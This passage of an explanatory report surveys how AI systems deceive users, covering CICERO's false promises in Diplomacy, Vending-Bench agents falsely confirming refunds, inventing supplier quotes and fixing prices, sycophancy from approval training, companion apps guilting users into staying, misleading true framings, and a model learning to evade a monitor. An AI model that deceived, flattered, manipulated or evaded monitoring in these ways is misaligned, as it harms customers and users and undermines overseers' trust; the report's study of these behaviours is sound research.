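Whether lying pays depends on how often the agent meets each kind of buyer. Let *p* be the share of buyers who value the bicycle at 1,000 euros. Honesty earns the seller an average of 150 × *p* + 50 × (1 − *p*) euros, and the false floor earns 250 × *p*, so the lie pays when *p* is above one third. If buyers are split evenly between the two kinds, the false floor earns the seller 125 euros on average instead of 100, but the average combined gain for seller and buyer falls from 200 euros to 150. An agent trained only on the seller's profit is rewarded for the extra 25 euros, with no penalty for the 50-euro drop in combined gain.

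Machines learned such tactics before modern chatbots existed. In 2017, a team at Meta trained a program to divide items with human partners. According to Park and colleagues, it learned to pretend to want items it had no use for, so it could later give them up as an apparent concession. Meta's researchers acknowledged that no one had designed it to do this.

Language models show similar behaviour. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had them bargain with each other by text while another model, with access to both sides' private information, judged their honesty. In one exchange between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the seller would have accepted $1.29 but presented $1.95, about 51% more, as a "fair price". Training models for better bargaining results made them stronger negotiators but less honest. When buyers and sellers trained together, the outcome favoured sellers. It also reduced the total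 gains from trade, as the false floor does when it drives away the buyer with 800 euros.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented a better alternative to the deal on offer, as when a buyer falsely claims that another shop is cheaper. OpenAI's o4-mini did this most. But some lies do not seem to help. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for contracts deceived by default, at a rate above 84% in single-round bidding. When the researchers explicitly permitted deception, the deception score of GPT-5's bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but its chances of winning did not improve. The paper suggests that the agents wrongly assumed that making more things up would make their bids more persuasive.

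These tests measure what models write, but not how many human buyers would believe a false floor. Buyers who know they face a machine may be harder to fool. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that Dvorak's team found distrust of language models among 3,552 players of economic games.

### CICERO and the limits of a promise

CICERO, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, plays *Diplomacy* by negotiating with people in ordinary English. In the game, seven players control European powers just before the First World War. They talk before submitting their moves, but the rules don't enforce their promises. Players need allies early on, but only one can win, so most alliances end in betrayal.

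Meta described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful", and one of the company's researchers said it would never intentionally backstab its allies. The developers had trained it on a subset of game messages that they classed as truthful and designed its messages to reflect its planned moves.

Park and colleagues checked these claims against the transcripts and rejected them. Their main evidence was the game in which CICERO, as France, promised to defend England in the North Sea after agreeing with Germany to attack there. CICERO won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. It also agreed to a demilitarised zone with England, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

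Meta's safeguards linked CICERO's messages to its planned moves, but did not require it to keep earlier promises when it made new plans. A promise could match the plan when CICERO sent it and become false a turn later, when the planner found a better move. This may explain some of the betrayals, but it is a poor explanation for the North Sea promise, which was false from the start.

A third kind of falsehood probably had little to do with planning. After a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner handled the movement of armies and fleets, so this excuse most likely came from the part of the system that had learned to write like human players. The lie may still have helped CICERO by making it seem human.

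Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later tested how much of CICERO's success came from its negotiating. They ran 24 games with 69 human participants, who knew in advance that they would face a bot, and CICERO won 20 of them. To measure persuasion, they recorded each player's intended moves before the talks and looked for changes that another player had suggested.

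| Measure | CICERO dealing with people | People dealing with people |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that changed the other player's moves | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |

CICERO was half as persuasive as people and broke its word less often, although people suspected it more. It won mostly by choosing good moves. In a further 180 games between copies of CICERO, Wongkamjan and colleagues varied whether some copies could talk. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 of the territories that decide the game, while the best form of communication added only about 0.2.

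The counts of broken commitments are rough. Only about half the messages the detection software flagged were real cases, and it missed 29% of the cases human checkers found. It also couldn't recognise a false offer of a general alliance. These limits make it unclear exactly how honest CICERO was, but they don't support Park and colleagues' description of it as "an expert liar". The transcripts do show that CICERO made false promises, so Meta was wrong to assure people that it wouldn't.

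### Agents that run a business

CICERO needed a planner built for one board game, but the language models that companies now use as agents are general systems. Recent tests give them a simpler objective than CICERO's. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The company instructs the model to do whatever that takes.

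In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,017, a record at the time. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model did so partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund. Inc. reported that the model had initially offered the customer $3.50. The false confirmation matters more than the amount, because a customer who believes the money is on its way stops asking for it.

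Opus 4.6 also deceived a supplier, according to Claude World, an unofficial site that summarised the results. It told the supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it also bought from competitors, and it won a 40% price cut. In a version with several competing agents, it steered rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

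In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* found that newer models still deceived suppliers. The table gives each model's average final balance and some of its reported conduct. The details for Opus 5 come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
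| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that called for refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

How much the deception earned can't be calculated from the balances alone. Opus 5.5 worked out false price histories and still made less than the other three. Measuring the effect would require running the same model with and without the lies.

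Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but had dropped its predecessors' other deceptive tactics, and that it performed worse. Dropping those tactics may have cost it money, or it may simply have been worse at the task. It used about five times as much reasoning text at its highest setting, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and it also did badly on an unrelated test. Its successor, Fable 5, went back to such tactics and lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

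Everyone these models deceived was simulated, and some of the simulated suppliers were dishonest themselves. TechRepublic cautions that the results do not prove a model would act the same way in a real business. An agent may treat such a test as a game in which lying is allowed, as in poker. But a company that told an agent in a real business to maximise profit by any means would be giving it much the same instruction as the test did.

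There is much less evidence from real shops. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that Luna, an agent that manages Andon Market in San Francisco, lied about store actions. It doesn't state whether a customer lost anything as a result. Andon Labs also monitors its real vending machines for deception and the scamming of customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a small network of seven machines with just over $14,000 in total sales.

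### Training on approval

An agent can also deceive people by pleasing them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them regardless of the facts. It deceives users who mistake the agreement for an independent judgement. If a chatbot praises every business plan, its praise gives no information about whether a plan is good, but users who see only the praise for their own plan may not realise this.

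Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put 5,000 euros into a food stall. The stall has a 20% chance of bringing in 15,000 euros and otherwise brings in nothing, so investing loses 2,000 euros on average. Suppose 50% of users click "thumbs up" after an honest warning and 80% after encouragement. Training on those clicks makes encouragement more common. The training never takes the loss into account, because users click within a minute and the loss comes perhaps a year later.

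Companies have good commercial reasons to use such clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) points out that users provide them for free and that satisfied users come back. In the paper's simulations, models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate users to get positive ratings. These models often scored hardly any worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the change. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it has done so in commercial products.

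There has been at least one public case. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

Sycophancy may come from imitation as well as from training on approval. Park and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which models tended to voice the political opinions that a user's biography suggested, such as support for gun control when the user was a Democrat. Larger models did this more, but additional reinforcement learning did not increase it. They inferred that sycophancy might be a sophisticated form of imitation, since people often agree with each other in the text that models learn from. The later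 simulations show that training on approval can produce manipulative behaviour, but they don't rule out imitation as a cause of sycophancy.

### Whether "calculating" claims too much

The word "calculating" suggests a mind that weighs up a lie and decides to tell it. This is partly true of Pluribus and CICERO's planner, because engineers can point to the component that compares the value of different moves. The finished robot hand did no such weighing up. It only repeated movements that had worked in training, when approval strengthened some movements and not others.

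It is harder to tell whether language models deceive by calculation. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies in its review of the simulated year, and noted that this had saved hundreds of dollars. That is evidence that the deception was connected to the profit. But the model wrote the review afterwards, and language models often give explanations that don't match what produced their behaviour. The bidding agents that lied more without winning more seem more likely to have been imitating hard bargaining than calculating. Opus 4.8 didn't use most of Opus 4.6's tactics in the same simulation, so the objective alone can't explain the lies.

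The definition by Ward and colleagues suggests rerunning the simulation with suppliers who always charge their lowest price, and making sure the agent knows this. If the agent stops inventing rival quotes, its lies depended on what it could gain from them. If it continues, they are more likely a habit. Even if it stops, this would not show that the model wants money in any lasting sense, because the people who set up the test told it to make a profit.

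Better instructions may be enough to stop an agent that lies because its instructions put profit above everything else, but an agent that lies out of habit may continue until the developer retrains the model. A shop can guard against false refund confirmations without knowing the cause by having the payment system send each confirmation only after the money has left the account.

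## Can true statements deceive when they are reframed?

A chatbot can tell a patient truthfully that a pill "halves the risk" of an illness, and the patient may still wrongly conclude that the pill is worth its price. A payment system can block a false refund confirmation because it contradicts the payment record, but that kind of check doesn't help when the statement is true. This kind of reframing often omits a fact, as obfuscating does, but it also steers the person towards a particular wrong conclusion.

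### Choosing the reference point

People tend to judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a starting point, and whoever describes the outcome can choose that point. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 Americans. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain.

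A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain result, although both groups faced the same choice, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 survive. People who read about 200 survivors compare the result with everyone dying and see a gain worth securing, while people who read about 400 deaths compare it with everyone living and see a loss worth gambling to avoid.

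*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, but at about half its original size.

Psychologists disagree about what causes framing effects. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the effect disappeared when the wording said "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, still found an effect after removing the ambiguity. The disagreement matters for deception because someone who thinks more than 200 people may survive has misunderstood the facts, whereas someone who understands them and still chooses differently has not.

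### Choosing the measure

Saying that the pill halves the risk of illness can mislead even when it is true. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 people get the illness in a year without the pill and 1 in 10,000 with it. The risk is halved, but 10,000 people must take the pill for a year to prevent one case. Of the rest, 9,998 would have stayed healthy anyway and one falls ill despite taking it.

Now suppose, with invented figures, that the illness would cost a patient 50,000 euros and a year's supply of the pill costs 30. If *b* is the patient's risk without the pill, then taking it is worth on average

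0.5 × *b* × 50,000 − 30 euros.

At the true risk of 2 in 10,000, the pill prevents 5 euros of expected harm and costs 30, so the decision loss for a patient who buys it is 25 euros. A patient who assumes a risk of 1 in 100 expects to gain 220 euros by buying it. The decision depends on *b*, because the pill is worth buying only if *b* is above 12 in 10,000. "Halves the risk" is true whatever the value of *b*, so the patient cannot work out *b* from it.

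The absolute figures can mislead too. A chatbot could truthfully say that the pill raises the chance of staying healthy from 99.98% to 99.99%, which makes it sound pointless. If the illness did a million euros' worth of harm, a 30-euro pill would prevent 100 euros of expected harm, so a patient who skipped it because the difference looked tiny would lose 70 euros on average. The most useful answer includes the risk with and without the pill and how serious the illness is.

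### Relabelling an option or the whole choice

A new label can change what people believe about an option without changing the option itself. A shop's chatbot might call declining the extended warranty "continuing without protection". The label is true of the shop's own cover, but a customer may wrongly conclude that nobody will pay for a repair, because the manufacturer's guarantee covers the first two years.

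A system can also change what a choice appears to be about. *Trilemma* (2026) tested how AI agents handle conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In one exchange over who should take which job, a model kept a personal reason private and argued that the job suited earlier work. To a colleague called Alice, the choice would have looked like a question of experience. Before sending the message, the model reasoned that its arguments were true and that Alice could believe them, and added, "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts."

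Many people would excuse the model in this case because it was trying to protect a confidence. A salesperson can use the same method to turn a question about price into one about being a good parent.

### A game character that misled with true statements

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a character in a text-based role-playing game that worked out what another player wanted, then steered that player towards actions that went against that player's own motives. The character used misdirection, meaning true statements framed strategically, in 95.8% of its successful deceptions, which is an unusually high share.

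The players were language models following 36 set profiles, so the figure does not measure how easily true statements mislead people. A separate paper on the research, *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents* (Starace and Soule, 2026), reports the share as 88.5%. Because the two figures differ, "about nine in ten" is a safer summary than 95.8%. The researchers built the character to deceive, so its methods may not resemble those of a model that deceives without being designed to.

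The figure also doesn't show that misdirection works better than lying, because it counts only successful deceptions. Suppose a character sends 950 misleading truths and 50 lies. If 10% of the truths and 20% of the lies succeed, misdirection would account for 95 of the 105 successes, or about 90%, even though each lie was twice as likely to work.

Starace and colleagues found a modest effect on the players, 7.3 percentage points across all profiles. It reached 15.1 points among players that wanted to explore, even though these players followed game characters' suggestions least often to begin with. Their general reluctance to take advice evidently didn't protect them from a character that had information about what they wanted.

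### Why fact-checking misses a misleading frame

A fact-checker who compares each statement with a reliable record will accept "This pill halves the risk" because it matches the trial results. The patient wrongly infers that the pill will make a large difference to them, but the fact-checker misses this because the text never states it. Software that scans a chatbot's answers for false statements has the same problem, as does training that penalises a model only for saying untrue things.

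Starace and colleagues cite a study in which Dogra and colleagues had language models act as lobbyists on actual bills from the US Congress. The models found wording that concealed a company's interest while staying literally accurate. Checking each sentence of such a bill for accuracy would not reveal whom it was meant to benefit.

To catch a misleading frame, an investigator has to find out what readers conclude. For the pill, they could show the chatbot's answer to a few hundred people, ask them to estimate the risk with and without the pill, and compare their estimates with the true figures. If most of them put the risk without the pill at around 1 in 100, the answer misleads people even though every sentence in it is correct. Some tests of language models do treat misleading framing as a separate problem. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a test called WOLF, based on a game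 of hidden roles, distinguishes misdirection from fabrication, omission and distortion.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps reframe logging off. When a user types "I'm heading out" to close the app, the chatbot may reply as if the user were abandoning someone or missing out on something. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often this happens and whether it keeps people talking.

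Researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt, a teasing hint or a refusal to let the user go. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, gave no such replies. Including it would lower the average to about 31%.

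The apps applied this pressure after only four exchanges, but only people who say goodbye can encounter it. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and the share was higher in longer ones.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six replies from the bot, most of them taken from the apps. After the reply, participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

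| The chatbot's reply | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaining that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

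According to the paper's summary, these tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times. The ratio of the averages is about 16 for messages but only about 6 for time spent. The most effective reply kept people for 82 extra seconds. A user who received it once a day and always responded the same way would lose a little over eight hours a year.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. In a sample of participants who kept writing after one of the five pressuring replies, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

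Few users are likely to turn against an app for using the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the needy and controlling ones made people more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had no significant effect on either. A company that tested its app's replies for both time spent and complaints would therefore tend to keep that one.

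The experiments are a limited guide to real use. Participants had no history with the bot, and the researchers told them when to say goodbye, so some may not have been in a hurry to leave. The researchers measured feelings and behaviour but not what people believed. Not all the replies rely on true statements; "I need you", for example, is a claim about feelings and belongs with imitating.

"I want to say one more thing" is harder to classify. The chatbot makes the sentence true by then saying something more. But the user may infer that it already has something worth hearing, when a typical chatbot composes its next message only after the user replies. The reply deceives people who stay because of that inference, and it manipulates people who know how chatbots work but still feel drawn to finish the conversation.

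### Whether a true statement can be a deception

The definition of deception that Zhong and colleagues proposed requires false information, so "halves the risk" is not deceptive under it, whatever patients conclude. It could still count as manipulation, which they compared to nudging, in which small changes to how a choice is presented lead people to choose differently.

Other definitions focus on the belief that a statement produces. Starace and colleagues adopt Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition and state that true but misleading outputs can satisfy it. They separate deception from persuasion by asking whether the influencer acts as though the claim were true. Suppose a company leads patients to believe that its pill will probably keep them healthy, but assumes in its own forecasts that the pill will prevent one case per 10,000 customers. By this test, the company deceives them,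 because it does not plan as though the belief were true.

A rule against deception is easier to apply if it covers only false statements. An investigator needs only the text and the facts, and a company can check its wording before publishing. Such a rule also protects ordinary speech, since every description has to use some reference point and some measure. A doctor who says "halves the risk" to a patient whose risk is 2 in 10 is summarizing fairly. But a patient misled into buying the pill loses 25 euros whether the statement was false or true. The rule would also give companies a reason to replace false statements with misleading true ones.

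A definition based on false belief covers both patients but is harder to enforce. The same sentence can mislead one reader and inform another who already knows how rare the illness is, so an investigator needs evidence of what people understood. This definition may also hold speakers responsible for their listeners' mistakes. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (2023), Sarkadi, Mei and Awad describe a marketing machine that never gives false information. It detects that most people wrongly think a quarter is more than a third, and uses this to make its offer look like better value than a competitor's. The company could reply that all the numbers were accurate and that customers deceived themselves.

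That reply would be reasonable if a few customers had made an unpredictable mistake, but it is weak here, since the machine chose the offer because it would cause the mistake. A true statement is best treated as deceptive when many of its ordinary readers will draw the same false conclusion, and the speaker can foresee this and gains from it. Under this standard, the doctor can still give a fair summary. A pill seller's slogan would be deceptive if the seller had tested it, seen how patients misread it and kept it because it sold more pills. The seller could have added "from 2 to 1 in 10,000" in only a few words.

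Even by this standard, some framing effects are not deception. In the disease problem, a person who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" holds a false belief if the true number is exactly 200. But someone can know that the other 400 will die, and so believe nothing false, yet still find the certain option more attractive when it is described in terms of lives saved. Repeating the facts would not help that person, though presenting the choice in both forms might.

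### The case for acceptable illusions

Some philosophers doubt that "deception" is a useful word for every illusion a machine creates. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares speaking devices and social robots with stage magic. He draws on Bruce Tognazzini, a former Apple software designer who argued in 1993 that interface designers resemble magicians. A designer hides the machinery so that the user sees an assistant that seems to talk, just as a magician hides the method of a trick. Tognazzini asked designers to be honest about creating such illusions.

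Coeckelbergh goes further and questions the sharp division between reality and illusion. He treats the use of a device as a performance that designers and users create together and share responsibility for. He is partly responding to critics such as Sherry Turkle, who objected that robots offer only "performances of love". In his view, being a performance does not make something wrong. He still leaves room for criticism, because he wants designs that give users an active part and points out that some people have much more power than others to stage illusions.

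Deception can also have practical benefits. Bots that hid their identity achieved more cooperation in the repeated game run by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. Starace and colleagues hope that deceptive characters in games will teach players to notice inconsistencies and resist manipulation.

Sarkadi and colleagues asked people in the United States whether an AI system may deceive on someone's behalf. They recruited 810 online workers, of whom 424 passed the attention checks. Each participant read five stories, one each about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company spokesperson and a government spokesperson. The deceiver was a person for some participants and an AI system for others. The stories also varied in whether the deception benefited the participant, targeted them, or involved only other people.

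Participants did not judge deception by AI to be significantly more or less permissible than deception by people, nor did they judge it significantly more harshly when they were its target. The study was large enough to detect even a small difference between AI and human deceivers. The result shows only that participants applied a similar standard to both, and all five stories involved jobs in which people expect some loyalty to an employer or client. The sample was not representative of the country, and people may be more forgiving of a hypothetical deception than of a real one that lost them money.

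When an AI system did the deceiving, however, participants assigned less responsibility to the person or organisation that benefited, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. A company might therefore be blamed less if a chatbot delivers a misleading sales pitch than if an employee does, even though the company gains as much either way.

### Consent and interests

Critics of the comparison with magic usually reply that whether an illusion is acceptable depends on consent and interests. People buy tickets to a magic show because they want to be fooled. They can leave when they like, and they don't make important decisions on the assumption that the ball vanished. A patient who asks a chatbot about a pill hasn't agreed to be fooled and may spend money because of the answer.

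Companion apps fall between these cases. A user may gladly accept the fiction that the chatbot is a friend without agreeing to face an obstacle every time they try to leave. Flourish, for example, is a companion app that lets people leave without one. Noel and Amanda Sharkey draw a similar distinction in work that Coeckelbergh discusses. They don't object to a puppeteer who makes puppets seem alive, but they do object to a robot nanny that lures a child into a false relationship and leads parents to overestimate what it can do.

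A good outcome doesn't replace consent. Suppose a health chatbot says "halves the risk" to frighten a patient into taking a pill that is worth taking for them. The decision loss is zero, but the patient might have cared more about side effects than the chatbot's designers did, and never got the chance to weigh them. People can agree in advance to a kind of illusion with clear bounds, as players of poker or *Diplomacy* do, but they can't agree in advance to a trick whose purpose they don't know.

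A company can test whether its users have agreed in this sense by telling some of them how an illusion works and asking whether they mind. Many users of AI companions might say they always knew the friendship was a fiction. Patients who bought the pill and then learned that it spares one person in 10,000 would be more likely to want a refund.

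## Do the five categories cover the ground?

The five categories cover most of the ways an AI system can mislead a user, but they overlap because imitating, obfuscating, tricking and reframing describe what a system shows or hides, while calculating describes why it does so.

### Three cases that fit several categories

A parent answers the phone and hears a clone of their daughter's voice say she has had an accident and needs 2,000 euros within the hour. The cloned voice is a case of imitating, and the false accident and deadline are a case of tricking. Either could work without the other. A stranger posing as a hospital clerk could tell the same story, and the cloned voice could ask for money without claiming an emergency.

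Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of parents pay when the call has both the cloned voice and the deadline, 15% when it has only the voice, and 5% when a stranger gives the deadline. If each payment is 2,000 euros, the average loss per call is 800, 300 and 100 euros respectively. Removing the clone would therefore save 700 euros per call, and removing the deadline would save 500. These savings add up to 1,200 euros, more than the 800 euros lost, because the techniques strengthen each other. An investigator therefore can't divide the harm between them, and an entry that recorded only imitating would leave out how much the deadline mattered.

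The call also counts as calculating if an AI agent tried several scripts and kept the one that brought in the most money, but not if a criminal wrote the script and chose the voice, because then the software selected nothing. The parent hears the same words in both cases, so no one can tell from a recording whether the label applies.

In another case, a shopping agent obfuscates by recommending a vacuum cleaner for 240 euros over an equally good one for 200 without mentioning that it earns a commission on the more expensive model. The agent may also reframe the choice by saying, truthfully, that the more expensive model has three times as many five-star reviews, when it has them only because it has been on sale three times as long. A rule that forced the agent to disclose its commission would correct the omission but leave the misleading comparison in place. Calculating also applies if training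 on sales taught the agent not to mention commissions, but not if an employee told it not to mention them.

A companion chatbot that says "I'll be hurt if you leave" is harder to classify. The sentence is imitating because it displays a feeling, and tricking because it gives the user a false signal about what leaving would do, so that they stay. In the phone call, an investigator could separate the voice from the deadline, but here the same sentence is both the imitation and the trick. If the chatbot produces it because training rewarded long conversations, it is calculating as well. A user who doesn't believe the chatbot but stays out of guilt is manipulated but not deceived, so the labels describe a technique, and whether it deceived anyone has to be determined separately.

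### Labels that can combine

Every case of calculating also belongs in at least one other category, because an incentive to deceive can't mislead anyone until the system shows or hides something. The other four techniques can occur without calculating, since a person can design any of them by hand.

The categories therefore work best as labels that can be combined, with calculating recorded separately and only where there is evidence for it. Because a case can have more than one label, the category totals can add up to more than the number of cases. If 70 of 100 complaints involve imitating and 60 involve tricking, at least 30 involve both.

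Even used this way, the list has no name for a plain lie. A chatbot's false claim about how often a washing machine breaks down counts as tricking only if "false signals about the situation" includes any false statement.

The evidence for calculating is also hard to get. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts three levels of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may deceive by conditioning, because whining has worked before. A poker player who bluffs deceives tactically, to make an opponent believe something false. Calculating, as defined for users, includes both conditioned and tactical deception.

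Planned deception and a learned reflex can look alike. In one example, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitoring program penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex, and we can't tell which from the summaries alone.

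### Hiding the true and showing the false

The military strategists Bell and Whaley divided deception into hiding the true and showing the false, with three tactics for each. In *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses*, Almeshekah and Spafford (2014) describe the tactics as a series of fallbacks. Someone with something to hide can mask it so nobody detects it, repackage it as something else, or, if neither is possible, dazzle people with confusing alternatives. Someone showing the false can mimic a real thing, invent a new one, or use a decoy to draw attention to something less important.

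This scheme separates methods that "obfuscating" groups together. The shopping agent could mask its commission by never mentioning it, repackage it as a "partner programme", or dazzle the customer by listing it among forty lines of terms. Masking calls for a duty to disclose, repackaging for a required wording, and dazzling for a required position on the screen. The five categories also don't cover decoying well. An agent that distracts the customer from the price by chatting about colours may not say anything false or frame anything misleadingly.

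Almeshekah and Spafford checked how much the scheme covers by comparing it with a nine-part list by Dunnigan and Nofi, which includes camouflage, lies and feints. Every entry either matched one of the six tactics or was an example of one.

Bell and Whaley held that hiding and showing always go together, even if one is only implicit. The cloned voice imitates the daughter and hides the criminal. The agent that hides its commission also implicitly presents itself as impartial. On this view, imitating and obfuscating differ only in emphasis.

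But hiding can also leave people uncertain without giving them a false belief. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* gives the example of a driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and takes a route that makes some progress towards all of them. Observers can't tell where the driver is going, but they needn't believe anything false. The paper counts this as deception, though the definition used for the five categories does not. By the same definition, a borrower who knows that a lender charges an undisclosed fee is badly informed but not deceived. The paper also notes that deceivers typically combine several of the six tactics, which is another reason not to force each case into one category.

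The six tactics have no place for motive, and they don't separate a lie from a misleading truth.

### Sycophancy, false reasons and time

Park and colleagues sorted the deception they found in general-purpose AI systems into strategic deception, sycophancy, imitation and unfaithful reasoning. They use "imitation" to mean repeating false claims from the human text a model learned from, such as the myth about cracking knuckles. Their definition excludes a chatbot called Anna that poses as a person, which is imitation in the five-category sense.

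The five categories handle sycophancy badly, because the false belief begins with the user. A customer asks a chatbot, "This warranty is good value, isn't it?" and it agrees. Calculating may explain why the chatbot agrees, but none of the five categories describes how its agreement misleads the customer. Sycophancy may also affect some users more than others. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which language models gave more inaccurate answers to users who appeared less educated.

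Unfaithful reasoning gives people false beliefs about why a system did something. In one experiment, a model gave an elaborate explanation for naming a crime suspect, although measurements showed that it had chosen by race. If the shopping agent picks the more expensive vacuum cleaner for the commission but says it did so for the suction, the customer doesn't know about the commission and also has a false belief about the agent's reasons. Most users would call the agent's answer a lie, but obfuscating is the only one of the five categories that fits it.

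This list is no more consistent than the five categories. Imitation is defined by where false statements come from, unfaithful reasoning by what they are about, and strategic deception by a motive.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* sorts deception into three classes by how hard it is to oversee. In behavioural-signalling deception, a system misleads people through what it says, does or appears able to do. In internal process deception, it conceals or distorts its reasoning. In goal-environment deception, it manipulates its surroundings, including other agents, to escape oversight. In this scheme, one episode can belong to several classes.

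These classes are too coarse for deception of users. The cloned voice, the shopping agent and the companion all fall under behavioural-signalling deception, and only the agent's false reason for its choice would add another class. The survey also uses "obfuscation" more narrowly, for polished and complex answers that conceal misinformation, so the term would not cover an assistant that quotes two correct interest rates and leaves out a fee.

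The survey usefully adds sustained deception, in which a series of signals keeps a person's beliefs away from the truth to the system's advantage. An AI companion that spends six months persuading a user that it depends on them has done something worse than one that makes a single doubtful claim that it will be hurt. Someone who labelled each message separately could miss this longer pattern.

### The kinds of deception that benchmarks neglect

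*From Hallucination to Scheming*, by Shi and colleagues, has the most detailed scheme. It classifies each case by how far the system was pursuing a goal, what the deception was about, and how it worked. The deception can work by fabrication, omission or "pragmatic distortion", their term for misleading with true statements, which corresponds to reframing. The scheme also records whether the target was a user, an evaluator or the training process.

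They distinguish seven things a deception can be about: the outside world, the system's own certainty, its reasons, its sources, its abilities, its promises and its objectives. The five categories don't separate deceptions by subject. A chatbot can make a false statement by inventing a medical fact or by inventing a journal article to support a fact, but a reader would check the two differently. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which models fabricated between 6% and over 90% of their citations.

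The seven subjects in Shi and colleagues' scheme leave out the two that matter most for imitating: who or what the system is, and what it feels. They classify GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment as a false claim about the world, and they exclude deepfakes. Their scheme therefore does not cover the cloned voice, and the companion's hurt feelings fit it poorly.

Their survey of 50 benchmarks found few tests of omission and even fewer of pragmatic distortion. Only three benchmarks touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main subject. One of the three, ELEPHANT, measures whether models go along with the way users frame their own conduct. False attribution also had only three benchmarks, compared with 21 for claims about the world.

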